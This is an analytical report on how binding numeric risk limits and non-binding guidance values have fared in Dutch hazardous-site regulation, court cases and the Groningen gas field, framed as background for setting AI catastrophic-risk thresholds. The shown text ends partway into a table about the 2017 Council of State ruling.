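# Binding Numeric Risk Limits and Non-Binding Guidance Values: How Each Has Held Up, and What It Suggests for AI Thresholds

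## What it means for a risk number to be binding

A numeric risk criterion is a figure, usually a yearly probability of death, that a public authority uses to judge whether a hazardous activity is safe enough. Governments have adopted such figures for chemical plants, filling stations, dams, nuclear reactors, gas fields, air pollutants and rocket launches. The figures are often similar, with one in a million per year especially common, but their legal force differs a good deal. Some laws prohibit officials from granting a permit when the risk is above the number, while others let officials weigh the number against jobs or cost and may allow them to grant the permit anyway. Companies and legislators who set thresholds for catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) face the same choice between binding and non-binding numbers, and the older regimes provide some record of how each kind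 has fared.

### Individual risk and societal risk

Individual risk is the yearly probability that a hazard kills a person at a given place, or in a given group. The textbook chapter TU Delft's *Safety Standards* gives it as the product of two probabilities:

IR = P(accident) × P(death, given the accident)

Suppose a polder, which is low-lying land behind dikes, floods on average once in 10,000 years, and a flood kills one in ten of the people there. The individual risk is then 1/10,000 × 1/10, or one in 100,000 a year.

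For planning purposes, regulators tend to attach the risk figure to a place rather than a person. The *Besluit externe veiligheid inrichtingen* (Staatsblad, 2004), the Dutch decree on hazardous sites, defined the risk at a location as the yearly chance of death for someone who stays there continuously and without protection, whether or not anyone actually lives there. Analysts join the points of equal risk into a contour on a map so that planners can see which houses fall inside it.

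A risk of one in a million is small by everyday standards. TU Delft calculates that a person exposed to it throughout life would lose about one day of life expectancy. *How safe is safe enough?* (Jongejan, 2008), a doctoral thesis on Dutch industrial and flood safety, cites a history by Kelly and Cardon that traces the figure to two cancer researchers who needed a measure of "negligible risk" and proposed one in ten million. The US Environmental Protection Agency later chose one in a million, and other regulators copied it.

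Societal risk, which the Dutch call group risk, is the yearly probability of accidents that kill at least a given number of people. Analysts draw it as an F-N curve, with the number of deaths (N) along the bottom and the cumulative frequency (F) up the side. The Danish EPA's 2009 survey, *Acceptance criteria in Denmark and the EU*, gives the example of a plant whose worst accident would kill about 400 people and has a frequency of one in a billion a year. The next worst would kill about 200, at three in a billion. The yearly probability of an accident with at least 200 deaths is the sum of the two, four in a billion.

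Regulators need both measures because a risk can look acceptable on one and not on the other. TU Delft gives the example of a car with a technical fault that kills with a probability of one in 100,000 per car per year. If the maker sells 1,000 cars, the country can expect one death in a century. If it sells ten million, the country can expect 100 deaths a year, though no driver's own risk has changed. Average deaths per year also don't show how many people die in each accident. An installation that kills one person every hundred years and one that kills 100 people every ten thousand years both average 0.01 deaths a year, but the public reacts very differently to a single accident with a hundred deaths.

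A societal-risk criterion is therefore a line on the F-N graph, of the form C/n^α, where n is the number of deaths, C sets the line's height and α sets its steepness. If α = 1, an accident that kills ten times as many people must be ten times rarer, and if α = 2, it must be a hundred times rarer, which builds in an aversion to large disasters. The Dutch line is 0.001/n², or 25 in a billion a year at 200 deaths. The Danish example, at four in a billion, is well below that.

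### From accident scenarios to a figure

These figures are calculated by a method called quantified risk analysis, or probabilistic risk assessment among nuclear regulators. Analysts first list the ways a site could release something dangerous, such as a tank collapse, a pipe rupture or a hose failure during unloading. They give each scenario a frequency, often from general failure statistics rather than the site's own history. They then use physical models to calculate how far a toxic cloud, a fire or a blast would reach, and how likely a person at each distance is to die. They weight the results by wind direction and strength, then add up all the scenarios for each point on the map to get the individual risk there. To get the societal risk, they count the people each scenario would reach.

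Each of these steps involves choices that can change the result. According to the Danish EPA, different groups' results can easily differ by a factor of 100 because the groups use different data sources. If the limit is one in a million, one team may put a house at one in ten million, within the limit, and another may put the same house at one in 100,000, over it. A legal limit is therefore only as firm as the method used to calculate the risk. For this reason, the Dutch government made a single software tool compulsory from January 2008. According to Haugen and Rausand's *Risk Assessment*, the Norwegian standard NS 5814 requires analysts to have the acceptance criteria in place before they begin, so that nobody can choose a criterion to suit the result.

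### Four legal forms

When a calculated risk is compared with a criterion, the law has to specify what follows from the result. It commonly does so in one of four ways.

| Form | Effect of the number | Who may depart from it | What follows a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit value | Caps the decision | Nobody, unless the law itself provides an exception | A court can strike the decision down, or the regulator can impose a penalty |
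| Presumptive benchmark | Settles the matter unless someone gives reasons against it | The decision-maker, with reasons | The decision stands or falls on the reasons |
| Guidance value | Informs a wider weighing | The decision-maker | No breach of the number, though a duty to explain may apply |
| Screening value | Sorts risks into those that need more work and those that do not | The analyst or regulator, by looking further anyway | More analysis |

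Dutch law uses different verbs to distinguish the first form from the third. Under the 2004 decree, a permitting authority must *observe* a limit value but need only *take account of* a guidance value. The same figure can be used for both, as with the Dutch one-in-a-million number, which is a limit value for a school and a guidance value for a sports hall. Both rules apply to the authority that grants permits or draws up zoning plans, and they affect a factory owner indirectly, through a refused permit or the conditions attached to one. Flemish authorities have gone further with their own limits, and according to the Danish EPA they could withhold a permit from an existing plant or prohibit the operation of part of it.

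A binding limit value can still allow exceptions. IPLO's *Afwijken van grenswaarden bij zwaarwegende belangen*, official guidance on current Dutch environmental law, explains that municipalities may exceed certain limit values for weighty economic or social interests. They must show that the aim is legitimate, that the departure is necessary and proportionate, and that it has enough public support. Such a limit begins to resemble a presumptive benchmark, but the legislature chose which limits can be exceeded and on what conditions.

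When nobody offers any reasons, a presumptive benchmark decides the outcome, so a risk below it passes and a risk above it fails. A guidance value does not decide the outcome on its own. The Dutch line for group risk is a guidance value, because an authority must justify accepting a risk above the line and, as TU Delft points out, a risk below it too. Omgevingsweb, a Dutch site on environmental law, describes group risk as not a hard norm. An official who gives no reasons breaches the duty to give them, not the number. The US quantitative health objectives, which compare the risk a reactor poses to people living nearby with 0.1% of their accident or cancer risk from other causes, are also guidance values.

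Screening values attract the least attention. The "Purple Book", the Dutch manual for risk calculations, lets analysts leave out any scenario with a frequency of one in a hundred million a year or less. This saves a lot of work and does little harm for a single scenario. But a hundred scenarios at that frequency, each certain to kill at the same spot, would add up to one in a million a year, which is the entire Dutch limit. Nobody would notice, because the calculated total excludes the scenarios that analysts have screened out.

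### Duties without numbers, and numbers that bind anyway

A duty can be binding without a number. British law obliges those who create risks to reduce them "so far as is reasonably practicable", a phrase that inspectors treat together with ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the British regulator, based its principles for applying the duty on court decisions. An operator who leaves out a cheap and effective precaution can in principle breach the duty at almost any level of calculated risk. HSE publishes figures, including a "broadly acceptable" level of about one in a million a year, but its *Expert guidance on risk management* presents the ALARP papers as guidance to HSE's own staff.

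Officials also sometimes follow a number that they could lawfully ignore. HSE advises British planning authorities on building near hazardous sites but cannot refuse permission. At the time of the Danish survey, it advised against new housing if more than 25 people would face an individual risk above one in 100,000 a year, or more than 75 people a risk above one in a million. Government guidance said that this advice "should not be overridden without the most careful consideration". Planners could still override it, but following the figures was easier.

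Before 2004, Dutch risk figures appeared only in policy papers. According to the explanatory note in the Staatsblad, courts nevertheless took them as their starting point when they reviewed decisions, although it was far from settled whether the figures were binding. The figures had less influence on planning. The operator of a new LPG filling station had to keep a set distance from existing houses, but a municipality that wanted to build new houses near an existing station did not have to keep the same distance.

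### How a criterion erodes, and how it hardens

Erosion means any weakening of a criterion in practice. There are five routes:

- An authority changes the number, either for good or by allowing a looser interim figure.
- Analysts or officials change the calculation: they assume lower failure rates, give more credit to safety equipment or drop scenarios, and the number itself stays as it was.
- An authority exempts particular sites, areas or activities.
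- An authority postpones the deadline for compliance.
- An authority abandons the criterion, by repeal or by ceasing to apply it.

The second route, changing the calculation method, is the hardest to see from outside. If two competent teams can differ by a factor of 100, a change of method can turn a failing site into a passing one without a vote in parliament. The number and the method may also be set at different levels of law. In the Dutch case, the government fixed the number in a decree, after advice from the Council of State, and left the calculation rules to ministerial regulation. From the start, the decree also included a looser interim figure and let the minister postpone deadlines in designated areas. Using those provisions weakens the headline number but is lawful, so it makes sense to distinguish this planned flexibility from later decisions to weaken the limit.

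Not every weakening is a failure. Jongejan argues that it would sometimes be reasonable to let risks rise, and better data can legitimately lower a risk estimate. Better data can also raise an estimate. If new calculation rules put the risk at a home or school above the limit of one in a million, the Dutch decree gave authorities five years to bring it back under.

A number can also become binding in a way its makers did not intend. Regulators usually publish a low figure to save effort. *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks* explains that some risks may be so trivial that spending more to reduce them is not worthwhile. This is sensible guidance for inspectors, but an operator whose analysis comes out just under the figure can then argue that the regulator has no right to ask for anything more, however cheap the improvement. If the regulator, a tribunal or a legislature accepts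 the argument, the guidance value limits what the regulator may demand. Those who want a strong number therefore have to consider whether it will constrain the operator or the regulator.

### Four questions for each regime

Seven regimes outside AI have left enough of a record for comparison: Dutch hazardous sites, the Groningen gas field, the British tolerability figures, the US nuclear safety goals, the US decision not to write those goals into reactor licensing rules, US cancer-risk law and the US limits for rocket launches. For each of them there are four things to find out:

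1. Who could change the number, and by what procedure?
2. Did anyone change it, avoid it or drop it?
3. Who sued, and with what result?
4. Which decisions came out differently because of it?

The fourth question is the hardest to answer. A number that never blocked a permit may have had no effect, or firms may have designed their plants to stay under it and never applied for a permit that would be refused. Documents seldom show which happened. Lawsuits are easier to count, but they cover only the numbers that somebody thought worth contesting.

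The seven cases are also a small, non-random sample. All of them have court rulings, official reviews or published analyses behind them, and a criterion that everybody quietly met or forgot would leave much less of a written record. The countries differ in who may go to court and in how closely judges examine technical evidence, and the hazards differ in how much accident data exists.

The timing of the Dutch decree also makes it hard to credit the outcome to its legal form. Jongejan describes existing arrangements as generally the product of "muddling through", in which historical events and coincidence play a large part, and the decree fits that description. In 1993 a minister told parliament that he intended to put the risk figures into law as soon as possible, but years of argument followed over which level of government should set them. Then, in May 2000, a fireworks depot exploded in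 Enschede and killed 22 people, and the legislation moved faster. The binding number came when politicians badly wanted safety, and that alone could have made it hold better for a while.

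## The Dutch individual-risk limit around hazardous sites

In May 2004 the Dutch government issued the External Safety (Establishments) Decree, which made legally binding the risk figures that had guided Dutch policy since the 1980s. The decree covers chemical plants, LPG filling stations, warehouses for packaged chemicals, ammonia cooling systems and some railway yards. It does not cover fireworks depots, although an explosion at one had sped up work on the decree. The government regulates those depots by how far a blast would reach, regardless of how likely a blast is.

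In the explanatory note that the Staatsblad printed with the decree, the government said that residents may count on a minimum level of protection, which the individual-risk figure provides, but that authorities have to weigh and justify the chance of a single accident with many deaths case by case. The decree made the individual-risk number binding and the number for accidents with many deaths non-binding, so the two forms can be compared at the same sites over the same twenty years.

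### The limit value, its deadlines and its gaps

The decree divides buildings into two classes, according to who uses them, how many people are there, for how long, and how easily they could escape. "Vulnerable" buildings include homes, hospitals, schools, day-care centres, and offices and hotels larger than 1,500 square metres. Smaller offices and hotels, restaurants, most shops, sports halls and swimming pools are "less vulnerable". Houses at a density of no more than two per hectare are also "less vulnerable", so a family on an isolated farm has weaker protection than a family in a street facing the same risk.

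| Situation | Individual risk per year | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| New site or new zoning plan, vulnerable buildings | One in a million | Limit value |
| New site or new zoning plan, less vulnerable buildings | One in a million | Guidance value |
| New zoning plan, where measures will bring the risk down to one in a million within three years | One in 100,000 during those three years | Limit value |
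| Change at a site that already had a permit, vulnerable buildings | The existing risk, up to one in 100,000 | Limit value |
| Existing vulnerable buildings | One in 100,000 within three years, one in a million by 1 January 2010 | Duty on the authorities to reach it |
| Existing less vulnerable buildings | None | No clean-up duty |

The transitional limit was one in 100,000, ten times looser than the final limit of one in a million. A plant already above the final limit could still change its operations if the change did not raise the risk and the total stayed within the transitional limit. Existing small offices and shops got no deadline, because the government judged that clearing them would cost too much.

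The minister could also designate areas that would meet the limit after 2010 or keep their existing risk as the limit. An area qualified only if its risk was no higher than one in 100,000, it was plausible that stricter permit conditions could not reduce that risk, and a weighty interest made the exception necessary. Authorities could also draw an agreed safety contour around one or more plants. The plants then had to meet the limit at that line, and only buildings with a functional link to the plants or the area could stand inside it.

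The limit also had gaps, because it applied only when an authority took one of the decisions listed in the decree, such as granting an environmental permit or adopting a zoning plan. If a municipality had an outdated zoning plan, or none, it could not use the limit to refuse a building permit for a house next to a chemical plant. A survey that the government cited found that in 85% of the municipalities examined, about half the zoning plans were out of date. The government announced an amendment to close this gap.

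The limit also applies to each site separately. A house between two plants that each cause a risk of 0.9 in a million faces a combined risk of 1.8 in a million, even though both plants comply. The government said that combined risks did not in practice exceed the one-in-100,000 figure for existing situations, and that a combined limit would be too hard to administer.

For more than 90% of the sites, officials don't calculate the risk but apply a distance from a table, for instance between a small LPG station and the nearest home. For most neighbours the limit is therefore a distance, which the minister sets by regulation and can change without changing the one-in-a-million limit in the decree.

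### The line for group risk

The decree sets no norm for group risk, but an authority must compare the group risk around a site with three figures: one in 100,000 a year for accidents with at least ten deaths, one in ten million for at least 100 deaths, and one in a billion for at least 1,000. These figures, together called the orientation value, lie on the line 0.001/n² from the previous section.

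The decree lists what an authority must cover when it justifies a group risk. For a zoning plan, the council has to report:

- how many people are in the area now and how many the plan would add;
- the group risk, and the plan's contribution to it;
- measures to reduce the risk, at the site and in the plan;
- the pros and cons of other developments with a lower group risk;
- how well the emergency services could fight an accident, and how well people could save themselves.

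The regional fire service must have a chance to advise before the council decides.

Group risk depends on how many people live and work around a site. The government said it had set no binding norm for group risk because a norm, whether a probability or a maximum number of people per hectare, is hard to write into the rules of a zoning plan. The cabinet promised to decide by 2005 how the law could regulate it. Nearly twenty years later, Dutch judges still accepted that a council could exceed the group-risk value if it had good reasons.

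There is also an argument of principle for keeping group-risk criteria non-binding. Jongejan holds that these criteria serve efficiency rather than fairness, and that they should ideally differ where reducing risk costs much more or much less than average. On this view, a uniform binding limit on group risk would be a mistake. A limit on individual risk has a different purpose, which is to guarantee each resident a minimum level of protection regardless of the benefits to others.

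The calculated group risk can also be too low. It leaves out road users and the site's own workers, and the government warned authorities that the calculation could underestimate the effects of an accident. An official evaluation, *Eindrapportage Evaluatie Groepsrisico* (2010), found that authorities also left out construction that existing zoning plans already allowed, so they did not see the full effect of people who could still move in.

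### Lawsuits over both numbers

The best-documented lawsuit over the orientation value concerned a zoning plan for about 350 homes and a primary school, which Amsterdam's city council adopted in February 2022. The land was the former site of a wholesaler of cleaning products, near a plant where the chemical company Albemarle makes catalysts for oil refineries. Albemarle feared that new residents would hinder its expansion and went to the Council of State, the highest Dutch court for planning and environmental cases. The court annulled the plan on 13 March 2024. Soer and Sillevis Smitt (2024) published a commentary on the ruling. Soer approves of the outcome, but he works for a consultancy that had written one of the reports in the case.

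The dispute was about nickel hydroxycarbonate, a toxic powder that tanker trucks deliver to silos on Albemarle's site. An accident during unloading could release a cloud of it. The city had not calculated the group risk of its plan. Its consultants had concluded that the effect would be nil or negligible, because the homes lay outside the contour where the individual risk is one in a hundred million. The city's main precaution was to require ventilation that residents could operate by hand. Soer points out that, under settled case law, municipalities may not impose such a building requirement.

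The judges appointed STAB, a foundation that provides expert advice to administrative courts, to work out the figures:

| Deliveries of the powder per year | Old zoning plan | New housing plan |
|---|---|---|
| 17, as the permit allowed | 2.96 times the orientation value | 3.00 times |
| About 107, as Albemarle wanted | 8.62 times | 8.78 times |

These are the largest exceedances on the curve. At 100 deaths, for example, a factor of three would mean a probability of three in ten million a year instead of one in ten million. The city stressed that its homes added only 0.04 to the factor and that Albemarle's own plans would add far more. STAB agreed that the housing made little difference.

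The court annulled the plan all the same. It said that it does not test whether an exceedance is acceptable, only whether the council has justified it and could reasonably regard the plan as good planning. The council had failed because:

- it lacked complete and correct information about the risk when it decided;
- it had never visibly weighed the need for housing against the higher chance of deaths;
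- it had ignored Albemarle's pending application to expand;
- it had never considered whether three times the orientation value, which went unexamined while the area was mostly industrial, was acceptable in a dense residential district.

The city had cited two earlier rulings in which the court accepted much larger exceedances, by a factor of 13.77 in 2011 and more than 50 in 2014. In the 2014 case, the new homes did not raise the factor, and the fire service had advised in detail on disaster response, escape and building measures. The quality of the reasons therefore mattered more than the size of the exceedance, and a threefold exceedance could fail even though the court had accepted a fiftyfold one.

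The judges examined the inputs to the calculation closely. When Albemarle claimed that its permit already allowed 49.5 deliveries a year, the judges asked STAB whether this would change its conclusions, and rejected the claim because Albemarle's own applications made it implausible. They left the method to the experts. The prescribed rules had no standard scenario for a solid like this powder, so the experts adapted one and RIVM, the Dutch public-health institute, approved it. Nobody had yet established the powder's dose-response relation, which gives the probability of death at each exposure. The court noted that a better one could change the assessment, but did not try to settle the question itself.

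The ruling also shows how much a justification duty depends on somebody bringing a case. Dutch administrative courts do not annul a decision for breaking a rule that does not protect the claimant's interests. Soer observes that this often prevents others from going to court on behalf of future residents. In Amsterdam, the company that caused the risk defended the future residents' interests because they happened to coincide with its own. In June 2024 the court applied almost identical reasoning to a neighbouring plan for about 1,630 homes.

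A council that lost a case over group risk could do the calculation, weigh the interests and, if its reasons were good enough, adopt a similar plan. If the plan exceeded a limit value, better reasons would not help unless the law provided an exception.

The individual-risk contour mattered in an earlier round of the same conflict. Amsterdam's zoning allowed a hotel near the plant, but nobody had built it. The decree protects both existing buildings and those a zoning plan permits. The limit value applies to hotels larger than 1,500 square metres, and the guidance value applies to smaller ones. Albemarle had applied for 120 extra deliveries of the powder a year, but reduced this to 90 because the risk contours for 120 would have covered the hotel plot. It also objected when the city refused to remove the hotel from the zoning plan. The Council of State ruled against the city in September 2022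 and again in June 2023, because the city could not explain why an unbuilt hotel should take priority over the plant's expansion.

A company therefore gave up a quarter of the expansion it wanted, without being refused a permit or receiving a ruling on the limit itself. A contour can also protect a plot of land with no people on it, as this one did. It put pressure on the company because the city had zoned the plot first.

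### One program for every calculation

When a limit is binding, a difference between two analysts' results can decide whether a house is legal. In 2001 RIVM compared several calculation packages and found that their results could differ greatly, even though all drew on the same Dutch manuals. Users' choices, such as how to represent an installation, added to the differences.

According to Van Xanten, Pietersen and colleagues (2013), in *Rituals in Risk Evaluation for Land-Use Planning*, the legislature wanted legal certainty, so it did not want whether a site met the limit to depend heavily on the choice of model or on expert judgement. In 2006 the government therefore selected the program SAFETI-NL, which it made compulsory in 2008. RIVM's reference manual fixed most of the input values. Oil & Gas Journal's *Safety analysis in the Netherlands* (2006) praised the Dutch criteria and methods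 for sparing projects "protracted and unproductive safety debate".

Group risk, which has a non-binding value, does not have to be calculated as precisely as individual risk. In the Albemarle case, the Council of State held that a council does not always have to calculate group risk exactly, as long as it shows whether the plan increases the risk and by how much.

Van Xanten and his co-authors evaluated the prescribed method for the Hazardous Substances Council, an advisory body. They chose the accident that determines the safety distance around LPG filling stations, a boiling liquid expanding vapour explosion (BLEVE). In a BLEVE, a tank of liquefied gas bursts, for example because a fire has heated it. The liquid boils almost instantly, and the escaping gas can burn as a large fireball. At a filling station, the main danger comes from the road tanker while it unloads.

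The yearly probability of this explosion is the number of deliveries, multiplied by the duration of each and by the probability of an explosion per unit of time. For a station that sells 1,000 cubic metres of LPG a year, and tankers without a heat-resistant covering, the evaluation found the following:

| Probability of a BLEVE during unloading | Distance from the filling point to the one-in-a-million contour |
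|---|---|
| As prescribed | 50 m |
| 50% higher | 100 m |
| Ten times higher | 190 m |

The area inside the contour is about four times larger in the second case and about fourteen times larger in the third. The paper describes a tenfold increase as "not unimaginable", since the prescribed failure frequencies are in doubt.

A simplified example with invented figures shows how a modest change can move the contour so far. Suppose an explosion kills everybody within 100 metres and has a yearly probability of 0.8 in a million. The explosion alone does not reach the limit of one in a million, so the contour lies close to the filling point, where smaller accidents add enough risk to reach it. If the probability is 50% higher, at 1.2 in a million, every point within 100 metres is above the limit. A disagreement of that size about one input can therefore decide whether the houses between the two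 contours are legal.

### Where the Dutch failure frequencies came from

The manual did not explain where its failure frequencies came from, and the evaluators had to search extensively to find out. They traced the BLEVE probability to three studies from 1969, 1974 and 1975, which mainly concerned steam vessels. Vessels in the chemical industry carry different loads and suffer more from contamination and corrosion. In the late 1970s, when risk analysis in the Netherlands was just beginning, Dutch analysts reduced the frequency from these studies by a factor of at least ten. The COVO commission's 1982 report included the reduction without justifying it thoroughly. Later Dutch reports repeated the result, which made it look better supported than it was.

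The Dutch method therefore gave a stationary pressure vessel a BLEVE probability of between 0.7 and 2.5 in ten million a year. HSE used one in 100,000, which is 40 to 140 times higher and draws on more recent data for pressure vessels. The higher British figure does not prove the Dutch one wrong, but the undocumented reduction is stronger evidence because it is a flaw in the Dutch derivation.

Another change came after the limit became law. The Purple Book, the older Dutch manual, gave a frequency of five in ten million a year for the sudden failure of a pressure vessel. It told analysts to add five in a million a year if they could not rule out collisions and human errors such as overfilling, or if standard safety provisions were missing. This raised the total about elevenfold. RIVM's 2009 manual left the addition out, on the assumption that sites had the standard provisions and that any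 missing ones should be installed at once. The evaluators objected that the Purple Book requires the higher figure even where the provisions exist, if collisions, corrosion or human error remain a realistic possibility.

RIVM also explained in the manual why it had kept an assumption about ignition that the evaluators call physically incorrect. It assumed that the probability of the gas igniting immediately depends on the quantity released, when in reality it depends on what caused the tank to burst. RIVM kept the distinction based on quantity "to remain in agreement with previous QRAs as much as possible" (QRAs are quantified risk analyses). The evaluators infer that RIVM recognised the problem but did not want new results to differ too much from old ones.

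Some of the Dutch assumptions are cautious. Under the prescribed dose-response relation, the fireball from a 26.7-tonne tanker would kill more than half of those exposed at distances up to 200 metres. The relation that HSE used gives 130 metres, and one from a standard handbook gives 70. The Dutch relation therefore increases the calculated distances, while the low failure frequency reduces them. The evaluators did not calculate how far the two effects offset each other.

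Fixing the inputs also meant that the result hardly reflected how safe a particular site was. The method used the same explosion probability for a filling station as for an industrial process plant, and it assumed that everybody would escape the heat within 20 seconds, whether they lived in a nursing home or a student flat. An operator with better inspections or better-trained staff got little or no credit for them. Fixed inputs stop operators from claiming generous credit for safety measures to get the calculated risk below the limit, but they also weaken the operator's reason to make the site safer.

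The evaluation examined only one type of accident in detail. Extending its findings to toxic gases and other explosions depends on the council's judgement that the weaknesses are typical. The evaluation concluded that the method gives no reliable picture of safety or of how to improve it. The group repeated this conclusion in a journal article, *Risk evaluation in Dutch land-use planning* (2014), and called for a far-reaching change in Dutch practice over the medium to long term.

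### Whether the limit held

The government set the limit at one in a million in a 2004 decree, and the figure was the same when a new act replaced the decree in 2024. The decree's scope did narrow, from cooling systems with more than 400 kg of ammonia to only those with more than 1,500 kg. Other rules may have protected people living near the systems that were dropped, but the decree's limit no longer applied to them.

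The largest reduction in the calculated frequency, by a factor of at least ten, came more than twenty years before the decree, so it would be wrong to conclude that officials weakened the calculation to escape the binding limit. When the government made one in a million binding, it in effect also made binding a calculation that already used the lower frequency. The idea of erosion better fits what happened in 2009, when the limit was already law and RIVM left out the addition for collisions and human error, which made the result more lenient. RIVM's explanation for the ignition assumption suggests something closer to inertia.

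The decree gave officials a reason not to change the calculation. It set a deadline for bringing homes back under the limit whenever new calculation rules put them above it. A tenfold higher explosion probability would have put homes up to 190 metres from some filling stations above the limit. Correcting the figure would then have meant moving filling points, closing stations or buying out residents. There is no direct evidence that this prospect deterred anybody, but a non-binding number creates a much weaker incentive of this kind.

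The Environment and Planning Act, in force since 1 January 2024, moved these rules into a new decree on the quality of the living environment. The binding one-in-a-million figure carried over, as a limit value for vulnerable buildings and in a weaker form for less vulnerable ones. The rules on group risk changed more. Soer identifies Articles 5.2 and 5.15 of the new decree as the counterparts of the old duty to justify. According to Omgevingsweb, an authority that decides on a permit must now consider the individual-risk contours, "attention areas" and the danger that an accident at one major-hazard site sets off an accident at another. Attention areas are zones around a site in which a fire, an explosion or a toxic cloud could reach people in buildings. The non-binding orientation value is not among these factors, and attention areas have taken over much of its role. The old rules still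 govern zoning plans that municipalities published in draft before 2024, so the courts will go on applying the orientation value for some time.

### The comparison with Britain

*Tolerable or Acceptable* (Ale, 2005) compared the Netherlands with Britain, where HSE's figures do not bind planners and the legal duty is to keep risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). It found that land use and levels of risk ended up "very similar" in the two countries, which suggests that legal force did not make a large difference. Ale called this surprising because the legal and historical settings differ so much. He argued that each country's criteria make sense only in the historical, legal and political context in which they were drawn up, and that the same figure does not necessarily mean the same thing in both countries.

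The LPG figures suggest one way this could happen. HSE's threshold for advising against smaller housing developments, one in 100,000, was ten times looser than the Dutch limit. But HSE assumed a much higher frequency of tank explosions than Dutch analysts did. The higher assumed frequency can offset the looser threshold, so the two approaches can produce similar distances between tanks and housing.

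Ale's article appeared a year after the government issued the decree and five years before the main deadline for existing homes. The Dutch land use he compared with Britain's had developed almost entirely under policy figures whose binding force was unclear, although the courts took them as their starting point. His finding is therefore good evidence that officials in both countries followed numbers they were not strictly bound by, but weak evidence about the binding limit's later effect.

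## The Groningen gas field and its individual-risk norm in court

In November 2015 the Dutch government adopted another individual-risk number, for people living above the Groningen gas field in the north-east of the country. It set out this number in a letter to parliament, whereas the limit for hazardous sites is in a decree. Within two years the minister had stopped testing gas production against the number, and the Council of State had to decide whether he was allowed to stop.

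The Nederlandse Aardolie Maatschappij (NAM), which runs the field, began extracting gas there in 1963, and annual production peaked at almost 88 billion cubic metres in 1976. Since about the 1990s the extraction has caused earthquakes, which have damaged buildings on a large scale. The strongest, of magnitude 3.6, struck near Huizinge in August 2012. The government could not easily stop production, because Groningen gas has a low energy content and most Dutch households had appliances that could burn nothing else. Buyers in Belgium, Germany and France also depended on it.

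### The Meijdam norm

Before November 2015, officials used an individual-risk figure of one in 10,000 a year for existing buildings. A steering group had called this reasonable in December 2014, given its estimate of how much strengthening the buildings would need, so the expected amount of work helped determine the figure.

The government then asked a committee under Henry Meijdam what level of risk was acceptable. In its final advice, the Commissie-Meijdam's *Handelingsperspectief voor Groningen* (2015), the committee started from the principle that living in Groningen should be as safe as living elsewhere in the Netherlands. It proposed one in 100,000 a year for every building, old or new:

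| Yearly risk of death from an earthquake-damaged building | What should follow |
|---|---|
| Up to one in 100,000 | The building meets the norm |
| Between one in 100,000 and one in 10,000 | Temporarily acceptable for existing buildings, if owners get the necessary measures within a reasonable period |
| Above one in 10,000 | Strengthening with priority, or an offer to buy the house so that the residents can leave |

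The committee suggested five years as the reasonable period, because the building sector customarily accepted higher risks for that long, but it left the decision to the authorities. The risk is that of a person in or near a building dying because all or part of it collapses in an earthquake, adjusted for how much time people spend there. The limit for hazardous sites, one in a million, is nominally ten times stricter, but it is calculated for a person who is always there, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

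The Minister of Economic Affairs accepted the norm in *Gaswinning Groningen-veld* (2015), his letter to parliament of 3 November. He left the five-year period open, saying he wanted a "realistic" period and would set one after consulting the official who coordinated the strengthening.

### Policy, permit conditions and statute

Under the Mining Act, NAM must follow an extraction plan that the minister has approved. Article 36 allows him to refuse approval or attach conditions for the safety of residents, among other grounds, but it contains no number, so in 2015 the norm was cabinet policy. The committee had called the looser figure of one in 10,000 a *grenswaarde* (limit value), but it attached no prohibition to the figure and instead gave houses above it priority for strengthening.

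The method for testing houses, set out in the technical guideline on earthquake-resistant building, NPR 9998, had no legal force either. The committee advised against writing the guideline into the building regulations until one or two more years of study had shown that its methods were realistic.

The minister's approval decision of September 2016 did bind NAM. It capped production and required the company to calculate how the risk would change if it spread production differently over the field. It also set two measurable warning values: 0.25 earthquakes of magnitude 1.0 or more per square kilometre per year, and a ground acceleration of 0.05 g (a twentieth of the acceleration due to gravity). If either value was exceeded, NAM had to report how it would reduce the risk. A breach of the one-in-100,000 norm did not automatically require such a report.

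The committee had also proposed a ceiling on ground motion, drawn from a map by the Dutch meteorological institute. NAM would have to reduce production wherever earthquakes exceeded the ceiling, but the committee warned that NAM should not treat it as permission to produce gas until the ceiling was reached.

### Counting the houses that fail

Applying the norm required finding out which houses failed it and how much gas NAM could extract without causing more to fail. In June 2015 the mines regulator, SodM, advised that NAM should determine which combination of production and strengthening would meet the norm. SodM (2015) reported in December that NAM had instead looked at a single production level, 33 billion cubic metres a year for 2016 to 2021. NAM called that level responsible because it believed it could finish the necessary strengthening in five years, so it was using the temporary allowance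 for existing houses to justify the production level.

For its 2016 plan, NAM calculated the risk to residents at production levels of 33, 27 and 21 billion cubic metres a year. At each level, it estimated that every resident faced a risk below one in 10,000 and most faced a risk below one in 100,000. It also estimated that strengthening 5,000 or more buildings would bring everyone under the norm at any of the three levels. The minister therefore could not use the norm to decide how much gas to allow.

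Others disputed the calculation. The regulator thought NAM's building categories were too coarse, or made the houses look sturdier than they were. A technical advisory committee on ground movement objected that NAM had left out falling objects, which made the risk look too low. The regulator also pointed to an error in the other direction, because NAM had not accounted for the benefit of steady production, which was expected to cause fewer earthquakes than production that varied with the seasons. The city government of Groningen asked why the risks in the 2016 plan differed from those NAM had calculated only months earlier, in December 2015.

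Inspections gave a less reassuring result than the model. By the summer of 2017 inspectors had assessed about 1,450 buildings, all of which needed strengthening. They had started where they expected the strongest shaking, so nobody could extend that result to the whole region. But builders had not yet begun work on these buildings, and the minister could not say how many more would follow or when the programme would end.

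The Meijdam committee had foreseen part of the problem. A detailed calculation for one house could take weeks, so the committee proposed a catalogue of about 60 house types, which together covered 80 to 90% of the homes in the area. Engineers would do the detailed calculation for one typical house of each type, and inspectors would then check how each actual house differed from it. The committee openly put speed above complete scientific certainty. It also wanted experts to update the estimates of ground motion every six months for the first year or two. These updates could change an owner's place in the queue twice a year, even if the house had not changed.

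### The ruling of November 2017

More than 20 parties appealed against the 2016 approval or its 2017 amendment, including residents, an association of people with earthquake damage, the province, municipalities and water boards. They argued that:

- the minister knew too little about the risk, and nobody had calculated the production level at which the number of earthquakes would stop rising;
- nobody knew how many buildings needed strengthening;
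- the number of earthquakes in 2015, which the minister used as his yardstick, was not acceptable;
- with so much uncertainty, he should not have approved production for five years.

NAM also challenged the amendment, which had cut its production from 24 to 21.6 billion cubic metres a year. It argued that the minister had wrongly dropped the calculated risk and that its model was good enough to test production against the norm. By NAM's figures, a larger volume would have met the norm, so the company responsible for the risk was defending the norm against the government that had adopted it.

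The minister's position, based on the regulator's advice, was that nobody could calculate the risk well enough to say whether production met the norm. The court examined the reasons for this in *Besluit over gaswinning in Groningen moet opnieuw* (Raad van State, 2017):

| Objection to NAM's calculation | The court's answer |
|---|---|
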